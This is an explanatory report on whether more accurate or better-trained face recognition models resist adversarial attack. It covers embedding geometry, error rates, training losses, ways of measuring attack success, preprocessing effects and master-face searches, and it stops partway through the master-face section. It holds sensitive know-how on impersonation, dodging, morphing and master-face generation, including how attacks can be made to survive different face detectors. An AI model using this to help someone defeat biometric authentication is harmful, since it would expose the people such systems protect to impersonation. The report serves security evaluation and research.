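# Adversarial robustness of face recognition systems: does accuracy or more training data make them harder to attack?

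## How a face recognition system decides, and how it can be attacked

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to identify a person or check a claimed identity. Phones use it to unlock, payment services to approve transactions, and border agencies to check travellers against their documents. Nearly all current systems use a deep neural network to turn a photograph of a face into a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. The system treats two photographs as showing the same person when their embeddings are close enough together in the embedding space, the space of all such lists. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep deciding correctly when someone has chosen or altered the input to make it fail.

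These networks have become very accurate on ordinary photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the field's best-known public test, rose from 97% to above 99.8%. A network that is more accurate or has trained on more faces is not necessarily harder to fool. Accuracy is an average over images that nobody designed to fool the network, and an attacker needs only one image that succeeds.

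### From photograph to decision

At an automatic passport gate, the camera produces an image with a face somewhere in it, and a detector draws a box around the face. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the crop until they sit in standard positions. This preparation affects accuracy considerably. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) tested their Google network on LFW. It scored 98.87% with a fixed crop from the centre of each picture and 99.63% with extra alignment by a face detector. The extra alignment removed two thirds of the errors with no change to the network.

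The network then maps the aligned crop to its embedding. FaceNet's original embedding has 128 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length one, which places every face on a sphere in 128 dimensions. Training shapes only the distances between vectors, so the individual numbers have no assigned meaning.

To compare the live image with the passport photograph, the system embeds both. It then measures either the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two vectors $a$ and $b$ or the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. For vectors of length one the two measures carry the same information, because

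$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta .$$

The squared distance therefore runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones.

The system accepts two images as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, or if their similarity is above a threshold. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, computed the best threshold on LFW for a public version of FaceNet as a squared distance of 1.159. That corresponds to a cosine of 0.42, or an angle of about 65 degrees. At that threshold, the system accepts any image whose embedding is within about 65 degrees of the enrolled one, whatever the image looks like to a person. All attacks on the comparison step are ways of getting an image's embedding into the accepted range or out of it.

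### Verification, identification and the two kinds of error

The passport gate performs verification, which takes one comparison to check a claimed identity. Identification is a search in which the system compares the new image with every entry in a gallery of enrolled people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, distinguishes between searches with and without a threshold. In a police investigation after an event, for example, the system can search without a threshold and return its closest candidates for people to examine. A search with a threshold suits aircraft boarding or access control, where false positives must be rare and a human seldom intervenes.

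A threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of one person with himself or herself that it wrongly rejects. For a distance $D$ and a threshold $d$,

$$\text{FMR}(d) = \frac{\#\{\text{different-person pairs with } D \le d\}}{\#\{\text{different-person pairs}\}}, \qquad \text{FNMR}(d) = \frac{\#\{\text{same-person pairs with } D > d\}}{\#\{\text{same-person pairs}\}} .$$

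Many papers call the FMR the false acceptance rate (FAR). A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, and the equal error rate (EER) is their value at the threshold where they are equal. The two errors do different harm. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST's Patrick Grother explains that a false non-match on a phone makes the owner try again, while a higher FMR makes the phone less secure.

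Operators therefore usually fix the FMR first and accept the FNMR that results. They have to choose a set of faces on which to set the threshold, and the same threshold can give a different FMR on another population. In its demographic tests, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used the threshold that gave an FMR of 0.00003 on pairs of police mugshots for all other comparisons.

Searching a gallery creates more chances for error. If the comparisons were independent, a system with an FMR of 0.001 would falsely match a stranger to at least one person in a gallery of 1,000 about 63% of the time ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore reports separate false positive and false negative rates for identification, and writes both as functions of the number of people enrolled.

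These rates apply to zero-effort impostors, which are ordinary faces of other people presented without any attempt to deceive. At an FMR of 0.001, an average face falsely matches about six of the 5,749 people in LFW. Some faces could match many more, and an attacker can search for them.

### What training does to the distances

The distances depend on the training objective, or loss, a quantity that training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. Most models in the attack literature use one of three losses.

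FaceNet uses the triplet loss. Each training example consists of an anchor image $x^a$, a positive image $x^p$ of the same person and a negative image $x^n$ of somebody else. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \left[\, \|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\|^2 - \|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\|^2 + \alpha \,\right]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A triplet stops contributing once the stranger is farther from the anchor than the matching face by at least the margin $\alpha$, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2 on the scale of 0 to 4. The demand is purely relative. It sets no limit on how widely one person's photographs may spread, provided that strangers lie farther out. Schroff and colleagues count this as an advantage, since one person's faces can then occupy an extended region instead of collapsing to a point.

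Choosing the triplets is difficult. Most random triplets already satisfy the condition, so the network learns nothing from them, while the hardest negatives can make it give every image the same embedding early in training. Schroff and colleagues used batches of around 1,800 images and picked "semi-hard" negatives from within each batch. These are images of other people that are farther from the anchor image than the positive image is, but by less than the margin.

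Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, avoid triplets altogether and start from classification. During training the network has to name the person in each photograph, and it holds one vector $W_j$ of length one for each identity $j$ in the training set, which acts as that identity's centre. With $\theta_{j,i}$ for the angle between image $i$ and centre $j$, the network assigns an image to whichever centre makes the smallest angle with it. On its own, this rule makes identities separable without making them compact. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the angle to the correct centre, $\theta_{y_i,i}$, by an integer $m$:

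$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{\|x_i\|\,\psi(\theta_{y_i,i})}}{e^{\|x_i\|\,\psi(\theta_{y_i,i})} + \sum_{j\neq y_i} e^{\|x_i\|\cos\theta_{j,i}}} .$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $N$ is the number of images, and $\psi(\theta)$ equals $\cos(m\theta)$ for angles up to $\pi/m$ and keeps falling beyond that. An image now counts as correct only if $m$ times its angle to its own centre is smaller than its angle to any other centre.

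Suppose the centres of two identities are 90 degrees apart and $m = 4$. In the plane through both centres, each identity must keep its images within 18 degrees of its centre on the side that faces the other, which leaves an empty strip of 54 degrees between them. In general, the strip is $(m-1)/(m+1)$ times the angle between the centres. The aim is for the widest angle within any identity to be smaller than the narrowest angle between two identities. Liu and colleagues derived that this requires an $m$ of at least $2+\sqrt{3}$, about 3.73, with two identities, and at least 3 with many evenly spaced ones, and they chose 4. As they raised $m$ from 1 to 4 on a fixed network, accuracy on LFW rose from 97.90% to 99.42%.

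ArcFace adds the margin to the angle instead of multiplying. Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, stresses that such a margin corresponds exactly to distance along the surface of the sphere. The loss, as *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) defines it, is equivalent to

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log\Big( 1 + \sum_{j\neq y_i} e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_{j,i} \,-\, \cos(\theta_{y_i,i}+m)]} \Big) ,$$

with $m$ now an angle and $s$ a constant scaling factor. The strip between two identities is $m$ wide however far apart their centres lie. That differs from SphereFace most for people who look alike. If two centres are only 30 degrees apart, SphereFace's strip shrinks to 18 degrees, while an additive margin of, for instance, 0.5 radians still demands almost 29. SphereFace also had a practical weakness, a "severe training instability" that its own creators acknowledged when Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in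 *SphereFace Revived*, proposed a more stable variant.

Both are angular-margin losses, which force a minimum angle between identities. The newer models in the family adjust this margin. MagFace ties it to the length of the embedding, so that sharp, well-lit photographs end up near their identity's centre and poor ones farther out. ElasticFace draws the margin at random during training. One version builds on ArcFace and another on CosFace, a loss that subtracts the margin from the cosine.

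This geometry is the best reason to expect accuracy to help against attackers. If each person's photographs sit in a tighter cluster, the operator can set a stricter threshold without turning away more genuine users, and an attacker's image must then land closer to the target's photographs to be accepted. But the losses enforce their margins only on photographs of people in the training set, while a deployed system compares people the network has never seen. None of the three formulas contains a term for deliberately altered images, either. Only experiments can show whether the empty strips stay empty under attack.

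### The models, and why LFW no longer separates them

Much of the evidence on faces that each match many people comes from one group at Tel Aviv University. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, attacked FaceNet, SphereFace and the face model of Dlib, an open-source software library. Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, added three newer models. The table describes the versions they used.

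| Model | Architecture | Training set | Images (people) | Embedding dimension | Distance | LFW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | ResNet, 29 convolutional layers | FaceScrub, VGG and images from the web | – | 128 | Euclidean | 99.38% |
| FaceNet | Inception-ResNetV1 | CASIA-WebFace | 494,414 (10,575) | 512 | cosine | 99.05% |
| SphereFace | 20-layer convolutional network | CASIA-WebFace | 494,414 (10,575) | 512 | cosine | 99.22% |
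| MagFace | iResNet100 | MS1MV2 | – | 512 | cosine | 99.83% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | iResNet100 | MS1MV2 | – | 512 | cosine | 99.80% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | iResNet100 | MS1MV2 | – | 512 | cosine | 99.82% |

A dash means that Friedlander and colleagues do not state the training set's size. On LFW, they kept Dlib's recommended threshold, a Euclidean distance of 0.6, and set the other five models' thresholds to give an FMR of about 0.001.

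A model's name identifies a method more than a particular set of weights. The FaceNet in the table was trained on fewer than half a million images, whereas Schroff and colleagues trained theirs on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people. Yang and colleagues tested other versions, a FaceNet with 99.2% accuracy and a SphereFace with 98.2%. An attack result for "FaceNet" is therefore evidence about training on hundreds of millions of faces only if the paper used a model trained that way. The models in the last three rows also differ from FaceNet and SphereFace in architecture, training set and loss. If they resist an attack better, we can't tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible.

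The accuracy column is less precise than its decimals suggest. LFW's standard test uses 6,000 pairs drawn from 13,233 images. MagFace's 99.83% amounts to about 10 wrong pairs and ElasticFace-Arc's 99.80% to about 12. That gap of about two pairs is no larger than the number of errors in the test set. Schroff and colleagues examined the 13 same-person pairs that FaceNet rejected and found that LFW had mislabelled five of them. The test also has far too few pairs to measure an FMR of one in a million, the level at which harder tests compare systems.

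Systems that score almost the same on LFW can differ more on other tests. Liu and colleagues trained the same 64-layer network architecture on CASIA-WebFace images with several losses. On LFW, the network reached 98.70% accuracy with the triplet loss and 99.42% with SphereFace's loss. On MegaFace, where the system must find the right person among a million distractor images, it ranked that person first 64.8% of the time with the triplet loss and 72.7% with SphereFace's.

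Friedlander and colleagues also tested their six models on RFW, a racially balanced set of faces. The EER was about 4% for Dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace, 0.4% for MagFace and 0.3% for the two ElasticFace models. The first three models' error rates were thus ten or more times as high as the others', although the gap on LFW was well under one percentage point. At an FMR of 0.001, SphereFace rejected roughly 30% of genuine RFW pairs. This spread helps in studying whether accuracy improves robustness, because the models differ in accuracy far more than their LFW scores suggest.

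Academic papers now tend to report results on IJB-C, a collection of still photographs and video frames from uncontrolled conditions. They usually give the share of genuine comparisons that a model accepts at a fixed low FMR. For commercial systems, the reference test is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page, when NIST split its older vendor test, FRTE took over the identity tests and a sister programme took over the analysis of images. According to the developer Neurotechnology, the one-to-one track has six scenarios, including border-crossing and kiosk images, and NIST's summary table lists 451 algorithms, one for each developer.

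Algorithms still perform differently on this test. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that the latest version of one commercial algorithm ranked 178th on the visa-border comparison in the January 23, 2026 update, while its predecessor had ranked 289th.

The top-ranked systems have low error rates. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* claims an FNMR below 0.65% at an FMR of one in 100,000, across all demographic groups, in the June 2023 round. That FMR is a hundred times stricter than the one in the master-face experiments. More recently, ROC (2025) and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) each announced top results in the one-to-many tests. These are vendors' own summaries, and vendors choose which categories to advertise. The results also concern zero-effort impostors, who don't try to fool the system, so a high rank isn't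 evidence that a system resists attack.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker has one of two goals. In impersonation, the attacker makes the system accept him or her as someone else, for instance to open that person's phone. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the attacker stops the system from recognising him or her, for instance to pass a surveillance camera. Yang and colleagues write both as optimisation problems. Let $x$ be the attacker's image, $x^r$ the reference image on file and $D_f$ the squared distance between two embeddings. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

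$$\text{dodging: } \max_{x'} D_f(x', x^r), \qquad \text{impersonation: } \min_{x'} D_f(x', x^r), \qquad \text{subject to } \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The images $x$ and $x^r$ show the same person in a dodging attack and two different people in an impersonation attack. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the alteration too small for a human to notice. It limits the largest change to any single pixel value when $p = \infty$, and the overall size of the change when $p = 2$. Dodging succeeds when the distance rises above the threshold, and impersonation succeeds when it falls below.

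Impersonation is generally harder than dodging, because an impersonator has to move the embedding into one particular region, while a dodging attacker can move it out of the accepted region in any direction. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. A claim that one model is more robust than another therefore needs to specify the attacker's goal and the threshold.

The attacker's knowledge of the target model matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel changes the embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. They may still be able to submit images and read the scores, or they may have only a surrogate model, a different network that they control. They can then build the attack on the surrogate and hope it also works on the target, which is known as transfer. Kilany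 and Mahfouz add an intermediate case, in which the attacker needs the target's weights only while training an image generator. White-box results show how badly a model can fail, but black-box results are closer to the situation of someone attacking a commercial system.

Attacks enter the system at different points. In a spoof, the attacker holds up a photograph to the camera, replays a video or wears a mask of the victim. An adversarial perturbation changes an image's pixels slightly, so that the embedding changes but the picture looks the same. Patterns printed on glasses frames can have a similar effect. A master face is an image that one system accepts as a match for many people, so it suits an attacker who knows nothing about the victim and has only a few attempts before the system locks. A morph blends photographs of two people into one, so that a document with that picture matches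 both. In a reconstruction attack, an attacker who has obtained a stored embedding uses it to produce a face image that the system accepts as the embedding's owner. Poisoning happens earliest, when an attacker plants images in the data before the network is trained on it.

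## Measuring attack success so that models can be compared

Researchers measure attacks on face recognition in several ways because the attacks have different aims. For example, a perturbation targets one pair of images, while a master face targets a whole population. Every measure counts the comparisons that cross the threshold in the direction the attacker wants, so the results depend on where the threshold is set.

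### Altered images

For perturbations, Yang and colleagues start from $N$ pairs of images. The attack replaces the first image of pair $i$ with an altered version $x_i^{\epsilon}$ that differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$. Let $C$ be 1 if the system accepts $x_i^{\epsilon}$ and the reference image $x_i^r$ as the same person and 0 if it rejects them, and let $y_i$ be the correct answer. The attack success rate is the share of pairs on which the system gives the wrong answer:

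$$\text{ASR}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,C(x_i^{\epsilon}, x_i^r) \neq y_i\,\big] .$$

At $\epsilon = 0$, the attack success rate is the model's ordinary error rate, which is the FNMR for dodging and the FMR for impersonation. A model that rejects 5% of genuine pairs therefore has a 5% dodging success rate before any attack.

A success rate at a single $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret. With a large $\epsilon$ the attack beats every model and with a tiny one it beats none, so differences between models appear only in between. Yang and colleagues therefore also look for the smallest successful perturbation of each pair,

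$$\epsilon_i^{*} = \min\{\epsilon : C(x_i^{\epsilon}, x_i^r) \neq y_i\} .$$

They increase $\epsilon$ until the attack succeeds, narrow the value down with ten steps of binary search, and report the median over all pairs. The median describes a typical pair, not the easy ones. It could stay the same even if a quarter of the pairs could be attacked with a perturbation a tenth as large, and an attacker who can choose among victims or photographs would target those pairs.

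A plot of attack success against $\epsilon$ shows both the success rate at each $\epsilon$ and the median $\epsilon_i^{*}$. The success rate $\text{ASR}(\epsilon)$ is the share of pairs with $\epsilon_i^{*} \le \epsilon$, and the median is the $\epsilon$ at which the curve reaches 50%. A plot of accuracy against perturbation size is the same curve flipped vertically, $1-\text{ASR}(\epsilon)$. The curves of two models can cross, in which case which model is more robust depends on $\epsilon$.

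These numbers also depend on how good the attack is. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, define worst-case robustness as the probability that no alteration within the limit changes the answer:

$$R(\epsilon) = P_{(x,y)}\big(\text{there is no } x' \text{ with } \Delta(x,x')<\epsilon \text{ and } h(x') \neq y\big) .$$

Here $h$ is the system's decision and $\Delta$ the distance between the original and altered inputs. An attack searches for such an $x'$ and can miss one that exists, so $1-\text{ASR}(\epsilon)$ is an upper bound on the true robustness. This bound can be far too high. For dodging on FaceNet, Yang and colleagues measured a median smallest perturbation of 0.92 with a single-step attack and 0.54 with a 100-iteration optimisation attack. Using only the weaker attack would have overstated FaceNet's robustness by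 70%.

Zhang and Sun add that weakness to one kind of alteration doesn't imply weakness to another, so each kind and size needs its own test. They propose testing every system on the same fixed suite of altered images. This is more than 200 times faster than attacking each system afresh, and it removes differences in how testers configure their attacks. But the suite relies on attacks transferring from one system to another, so it might miss a weakness that only a tailored attack can find.

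### Faces that match many people

For master faces, Shmelkin and colleagues count people instead of pairs. Their mean set coverage, or coverage for short, is

$$\text{MSC} = 100 \times \frac{\#\{\text{people whom at least one of the attacker's faces matches}\}}{\#\{\text{people in the test set}\}} ,$$

with one photograph per person. Someone whom two master faces match counts once. A nine-face coverage of 40% is useful to an attacker only if the system allows nine attempts. The percentage also leaves out who the matched people are. It could consist of two fifths of every age group, or of nearly all the older men and few others.

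Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, use two averages over the $k$ master faces in a set:

$$\text{sample-coverage} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\#\{\text{images that face } j \text{ matches}\}}{\#\{\text{images}\}}, \qquad \text{identity-coverage} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\#\{\text{people with at least one image that face } j \text{ matches}\}}{\#\{\text{people}\}} .$$

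Averages per face, such as identity-coverage, don't account for overlap in the people that the faces match. If nine faces each match a different 2% of people, their identity-coverage is 2% and their mean set coverage is 18%. Nine copies of one of those faces have the same identity-coverage, but their mean set coverage is only 2%. Identity-coverage also rises with the number of photographs per person, since each photograph is another chance to match.

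In one of Terhörst and colleagues' tests on LFW, with a loose threshold, the sample-coverage was 8.73% and the identity-coverage was 1.05%. Identity-coverage could never be lower than sample-coverage if every person had the same number of photographs. LFW contains many photographs of a few famous people, and matches with those people may explain part of the gap. The gap is large enough that the two columns are not safe to compare with each other.

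### Spoofs and morphs

For a spoof, or presentation attack, the basic measure is the share of presentations that the system accepts as the victim. A morph has to match two people, so it succeeds only if the worse of its two comparisons passes. If $D_{m,1}$ and $D_{m,2}$ are the distances between morph $m$ and a fresh photograph of each contributor, the match rate of $M$ morphs at threshold $d$ is

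$$\text{match rate}(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(D_{m,1}, D_{m,2}) \le d\big] .$$

Averaging over single comparisons gives a higher success rate than requiring both contributors to match. If each contributor matches 80% of the time, independently of the other, the average is 80%, but both match only 64% of the time.

The right baseline for a spoof's match rate is $1-\text{FNMR}$, the share of genuine attempts that the system accepts, because a good photograph of the victim should match about as often as the victim does. The match rate covers only the comparison step. If a separate spoof detector stops 90% of spoofs and the comparison accepts 95% of the rest, 9.5% of all spoofs get through.

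An attacker can also use a master face in a presentation attack by showing it to a camera. Coverage figures normally come from digital files that haven't passed through a camera. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) simulated the presentation step and found that master faces generally still matched many people.

### Why models need the same false match rate

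Suppose an attack alters an image so that the attacker's embedding is 70 degrees from the victim's. With the same model and the same altered image, the attack fails if the system accepts angles up to 65 degrees and succeeds if it accepts angles up to 75.

Terhörst and colleagues tested one set of published master faces against ArcFace on Adience, a collection of about 26,000 images. As they tightened the threshold from an FMR of 0.1 to 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, sample-coverage fell from 7.13% to 0.76%, 0.07% and 0.01%. The model and the faces stayed the same, yet sample-coverage fell by a factor of about 700. At every threshold the master faces did no better than ordinary faces, whose expected sample-coverage equals the FMR.

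Comparisons between models often don't control for this factor. Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold to the value that made it most accurate on LFW. Half of LFW's test pairs show the same person, so the FMR and FNMR at that threshold add up to twice the overall error rate. Their SphereFace model was 98.2% accurate, so the two rates add up to 3.6%, and the FMR could be anywhere from zero to 3.6%. Their best models were 99.7% accurate, so their FMR was at most 0.6%.

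One of their comparisons looks like a threshold effect. They trained the same architecture with CosFace's loss and with SphereFace's. The CosFace version needed larger perturbations for dodging (median 0.85 against 0.70) and smaller ones for impersonation (0.55 against 0.63). A looser effective threshold would produce this pattern, because it makes a face harder to hide and easier to imitate. A real difference between the embeddings could also produce it, and only testing both models at the same false match rate could distinguish the two explanations.

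When models are compared at the same false match rate (FMR), that rate must be measured on the same image pairs, since it varies between populations. Reporting the false non-match rate (FNMR) also helps. For example, SphereFace rejects about 30% of genuine pairs on RFW, so a dodging attacker would succeed about 30% of the time without altering an image.

To find out whether one model resists deliberate attacks better than another, the comparison has to hold the FMR fixed. Matching the FNMR instead is a reasonable alternative, because an operator who buys a more accurate model can set a stricter threshold without falsely rejecting more customers, and that makes the system more secure. But this gain is simply the lower FMR that accuracy brings against zero-effort impostors.

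### What a few ordinary faces would achieve

Where papers have used different FMRs, a chance level makes their coverage results easier to compare. An ordinary face fails to match a given stranger with probability $1-\text{FMR}$. If the attempts are independent, $k$ ordinary faces all fail with probability $(1-\text{FMR})^k$, so the share of people whom at least one of them matches is

$$P_k = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^k .$$

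The coverage ratio is the attacker's coverage $C_k$, written as a fraction, divided by this chance level:

$$\text{coverage ratio} = \frac{C_k}{1-(1-\text{FMR})^k} .$$

A ratio of 1 means the attack does no better than $k$ ordinary faces. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/P_k$. The table gives both values for nine faces at the FMRs that Friedlander and colleagues used.

| FMR | Where it applies | Chance level for nine faces | Highest possible ratio |
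|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | LFW, all models except Dlib | 0.9% | 112 |
| 0.003 | RFW, both ElasticFace models | 2.7% | 37 |
| 0.004 | RFW, MagFace | 3.5% | 28 |
| 0.04 | RFW, Dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace | 31% | 3.3 |

The RFW rates differ because Friedlander and colleagues set each model's threshold at its equal error rate, which is lower for a more accurate model. Nine ordinary faces would cover about 31% of people on the three older models and about 3% on the three newer ones. A raw comparison of coverage on RFW would therefore make the newer models look about ten times more robust, even without an attack.

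The ceiling distorts comparisons in a different way. At an FMR of 0.04, an attack that covers everybody has a ratio of only 3.3, while at 0.001, an attack that covers 9% of people has a ratio of 10. The ratios alone would make the second attack look far more dangerous. The ratio is most useful at low FMRs, where it can vary more widely.

The independence assumption is false because some people's photographs are easier to match than others'. Any such variation makes the formula overstate the expected coverage of randomly drawn faces. Suppose half of a population never matches anyone and the other half matches each ordinary face with probability 0.08, for an average FMR of 0.04. Nine random faces then cover 26% of people instead of the 31% the formula gives, because repeated matches fall on the same people. Since the formula overstates the random baseline, a ratio well above 1 is still evidence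 of a better-than-random attack. Testers can avoid the assumption by drawing many random sets of $k$ faces from the test data and measuring their coverage.

Attacking faces also differ in how many enrolled people they match. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009) defines an input's acceptance rate as the probability that the system accepts it as a given enrolled person, averaged over everyone enrolled. The FMR is roughly the average of this rate over ordinary inputs. Biometrics researchers call an input with an unusually high rate a wolf, and the wolf attack probability is the highest rate that any input can reach. Coverage by a single master face estimates that face's acceptance rate, so it gives a lower bound on the wolf attack probability.

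Picking the best face from a large random sample is enough to find strong wolves. Shmelkin and colleagues ran a random search over computer-generated faces as a baseline, and the best single face covered between 4.7% and 9.9% of new people, depending on the model. An average face covers 0.1% at an FMR of 0.001. A high ratio between the best face's coverage and the average can therefore come from selection alone, without optimisation.

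*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same comparison, dividing its attack's success rate by that of zero-effort impostors with the same number of tries. For 5 to 30 tries, it reports 2.03 to 8.17 times the baseline at an FMR of 0.0001, and 1.75 to 9.50 times at 0.00001. These multiples should be reported with the absolute rates, because a large multiple of a very low rate is still low. At an FMR of 0.00001, 30 zero-effort tries succeed about 0.03% of the time, and even 9.5 times that is below 0.3%.

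### Other differences between tests

Some systems, such as Dlib, come with a preset threshold. If Dlib's preset gives a higher FMR on LFW than the 0.001 used for the other models, part of its higher coverage comes from the threshold. Friedlander and colleagues suggest that the other models have lower coverage because their larger embeddings let them separate faces better, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate this effect.

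The measured size of a perturbation depends on the pixel scale. A change of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 and 0.06 on a scale of −1 to 1. The overall ($\ell_2$) size also grows with the number of pixels. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ size is 43% larger for a 160 by 160 input than for a 112 by 112 one. Yang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the $\ell_2$ size by the square root of the number of pixel values.

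Small test sets make the FMR uncertain. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) notes that the number of comparisons limits the lowest FMR a test can establish. LFW's standard test has 3,000 different-person pairs, so an FMR of 0.001 means only three false matches. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.003, which puts the chance level for nine faces between 0.2% and 2.6%. Even 27 false accepts leave a wide interval, from 0.36% to 0.81% around an estimate of 0.56%, in a fingerprint example from *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint Based Biometric Cryptosystems* (2013). Comparing everyone in LFW with everyone else gives more than 16 million pairs, but these are far from independent because they reuse the same 5,749 people.

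Coverage has the same problem. Terhörst and colleagues criticise earlier master-face work for using test sets as small as 58 people, where one more match raises coverage by 1.7 percentage points.

They also criticise some attacks for optimising and testing on the same people. Friedlander and colleagues do this in their nine-face results on LFW, which use all 5,749 identities, but for their RFW results they keep 1,559 people aside for testing. On RFW, coverage of ElasticFace-Arc fell from 13.2% of the people used in the search to 6.2% of new people, while coverage of Dlib stayed at about 84%. Scores without a separate test group can therefore understate the difference between models.

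Researchers can avoid most of these problems by copying an earlier setup exactly. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) did so to compare a new master-face attack with an older one, using FaceNet with the same training set, FMR (0.001) and 5,749 people from LFW.

### How cropping changes the success rate

The detector that finds and crops the face can matter as much as the model. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, kept the model fixed and changed only how the images were prepared. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities. The attacker had full access to the target's ArcFace model, but the attack and the target could use different face detectors or resizing methods. For each setup, they set the threshold to give an FMR of 0.05.

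At least 99% of attacked images escaped recognition when both sides used the same detector, but as few as 22% did when the detectors differed. The table shows some of the results for LowKey, an attack designed to protect photographs on social media. The third column gives the average cosine similarity between a clean photograph of a person and nine attacked photographs of the same person, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

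| Detector used by the attack | Detector used by the target | Similarity after the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | −0.25 | 100% |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | −0.02 | 99% |
| MTCNN | Dlib | 0.33 | 96% |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 0.18 | 66% |
| OpenCV | MediaPipe | 0.31 | 95% |
| MediaPipe | OpenCV | 0.35 | 22% |

The last two rows have almost the same similarity but very different success rates, probably because their thresholds differ. Different crops produce different similarity scores between strangers, so an FMR of 0.05 corresponds to a different threshold for each detector, and the OpenCV threshold is apparently much lower than the MediaPipe one. These setups can therefore be compared by success rate at the same FMR, but not by similarity score. An FMR of 0.05 is also very loose. At 0.001 the thresholds would be stricter and dodging easier, so the lowest success rates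 would probably rise.

Croft and colleagues found that the resizing method made little difference, with one exception. With LowKey, the similarity between a clean photograph and its attacked version stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 for all combinations of four methods. When a different attack, MIM, used nearest-neighbour resizing while building its perturbations, the similarity stayed at 0.87 or higher whatever method the target used, so the attack barely worked. With the other three methods, MIM brought the similarity below zero.

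These tests reused the crop from the original photograph. A real system would detect the face again in the altered image, and the perturbation slightly shifts the detected box. When Croft and colleagues repeated the detection with the same detector, the old and new boxes overlapped by about 93%, but the small difference raised the similarity after LowKey from −0.58 to −0.30. An attack that ignores this step therefore loses some strength, even if the attacker knows the model and the detector.

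Attackers can recover much of the lost success by optimising over several crops at once. When Croft and colleagues averaged the attack's objective over five detectors' crops and four resizing methods, LowKey's success rate against the OpenCV setup rose from 66% to 90%. A low success rate against an unfamiliar detector may therefore result more from the attack overfitting to one crop than from robustness in the embedding.

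## Master faces: one image that matches many people

An attacker with a master face doesn't need to know anything about the victim, because the attack relies on false matches. More accurate models make fewer false matches, so accuracy should help against this attack.

### From partial fingerprints to whole faces

The idea comes from fingerprint recognition. Small sensors read only part of a fingertip, and a partial print distinguishes people less well than a full one. Roy, Memon and Ross (2017) used this weakness to construct MasterPrints, partial fingerprints that each match many users. As Friedlander and colleagues explain, this method produced only templates, the stored form of a print, whereas an attacker needs an image. Bontrager and colleagues (2018) produced images by searching the inputs of a fingerprint-generating neural network for prints that matched as many people as possible.

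Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, applied the same kind of search to faces. They generated the faces with StyleGAN, which turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic portrait of a nonexistent person. They used only public models and an ordinary PC without a graphics processor. In less than 24 hours they found a face that matched 30% to 35% of the people in their LFW test sets, none of whose photos had been used in the search.

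Their threshold was loose because they set it at the equal error rate. In a 2021 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues reported that ordinary faces matched 2.3% of people in one LFW test set and 3.3% in the other, while a master face built in the same way matched 29.9% and 34.7%, or 10 to 13 times as many people.

### How the search works

Let $z$ be the list of numbers that goes into the generator $G$, and let $D$ be a set of photographs with one per person. Shmelkin and colleagues look for the input whose face matches the most people:

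$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the system accepts } G(z) \text{ and } x \text{ as the same person}\big] .$$

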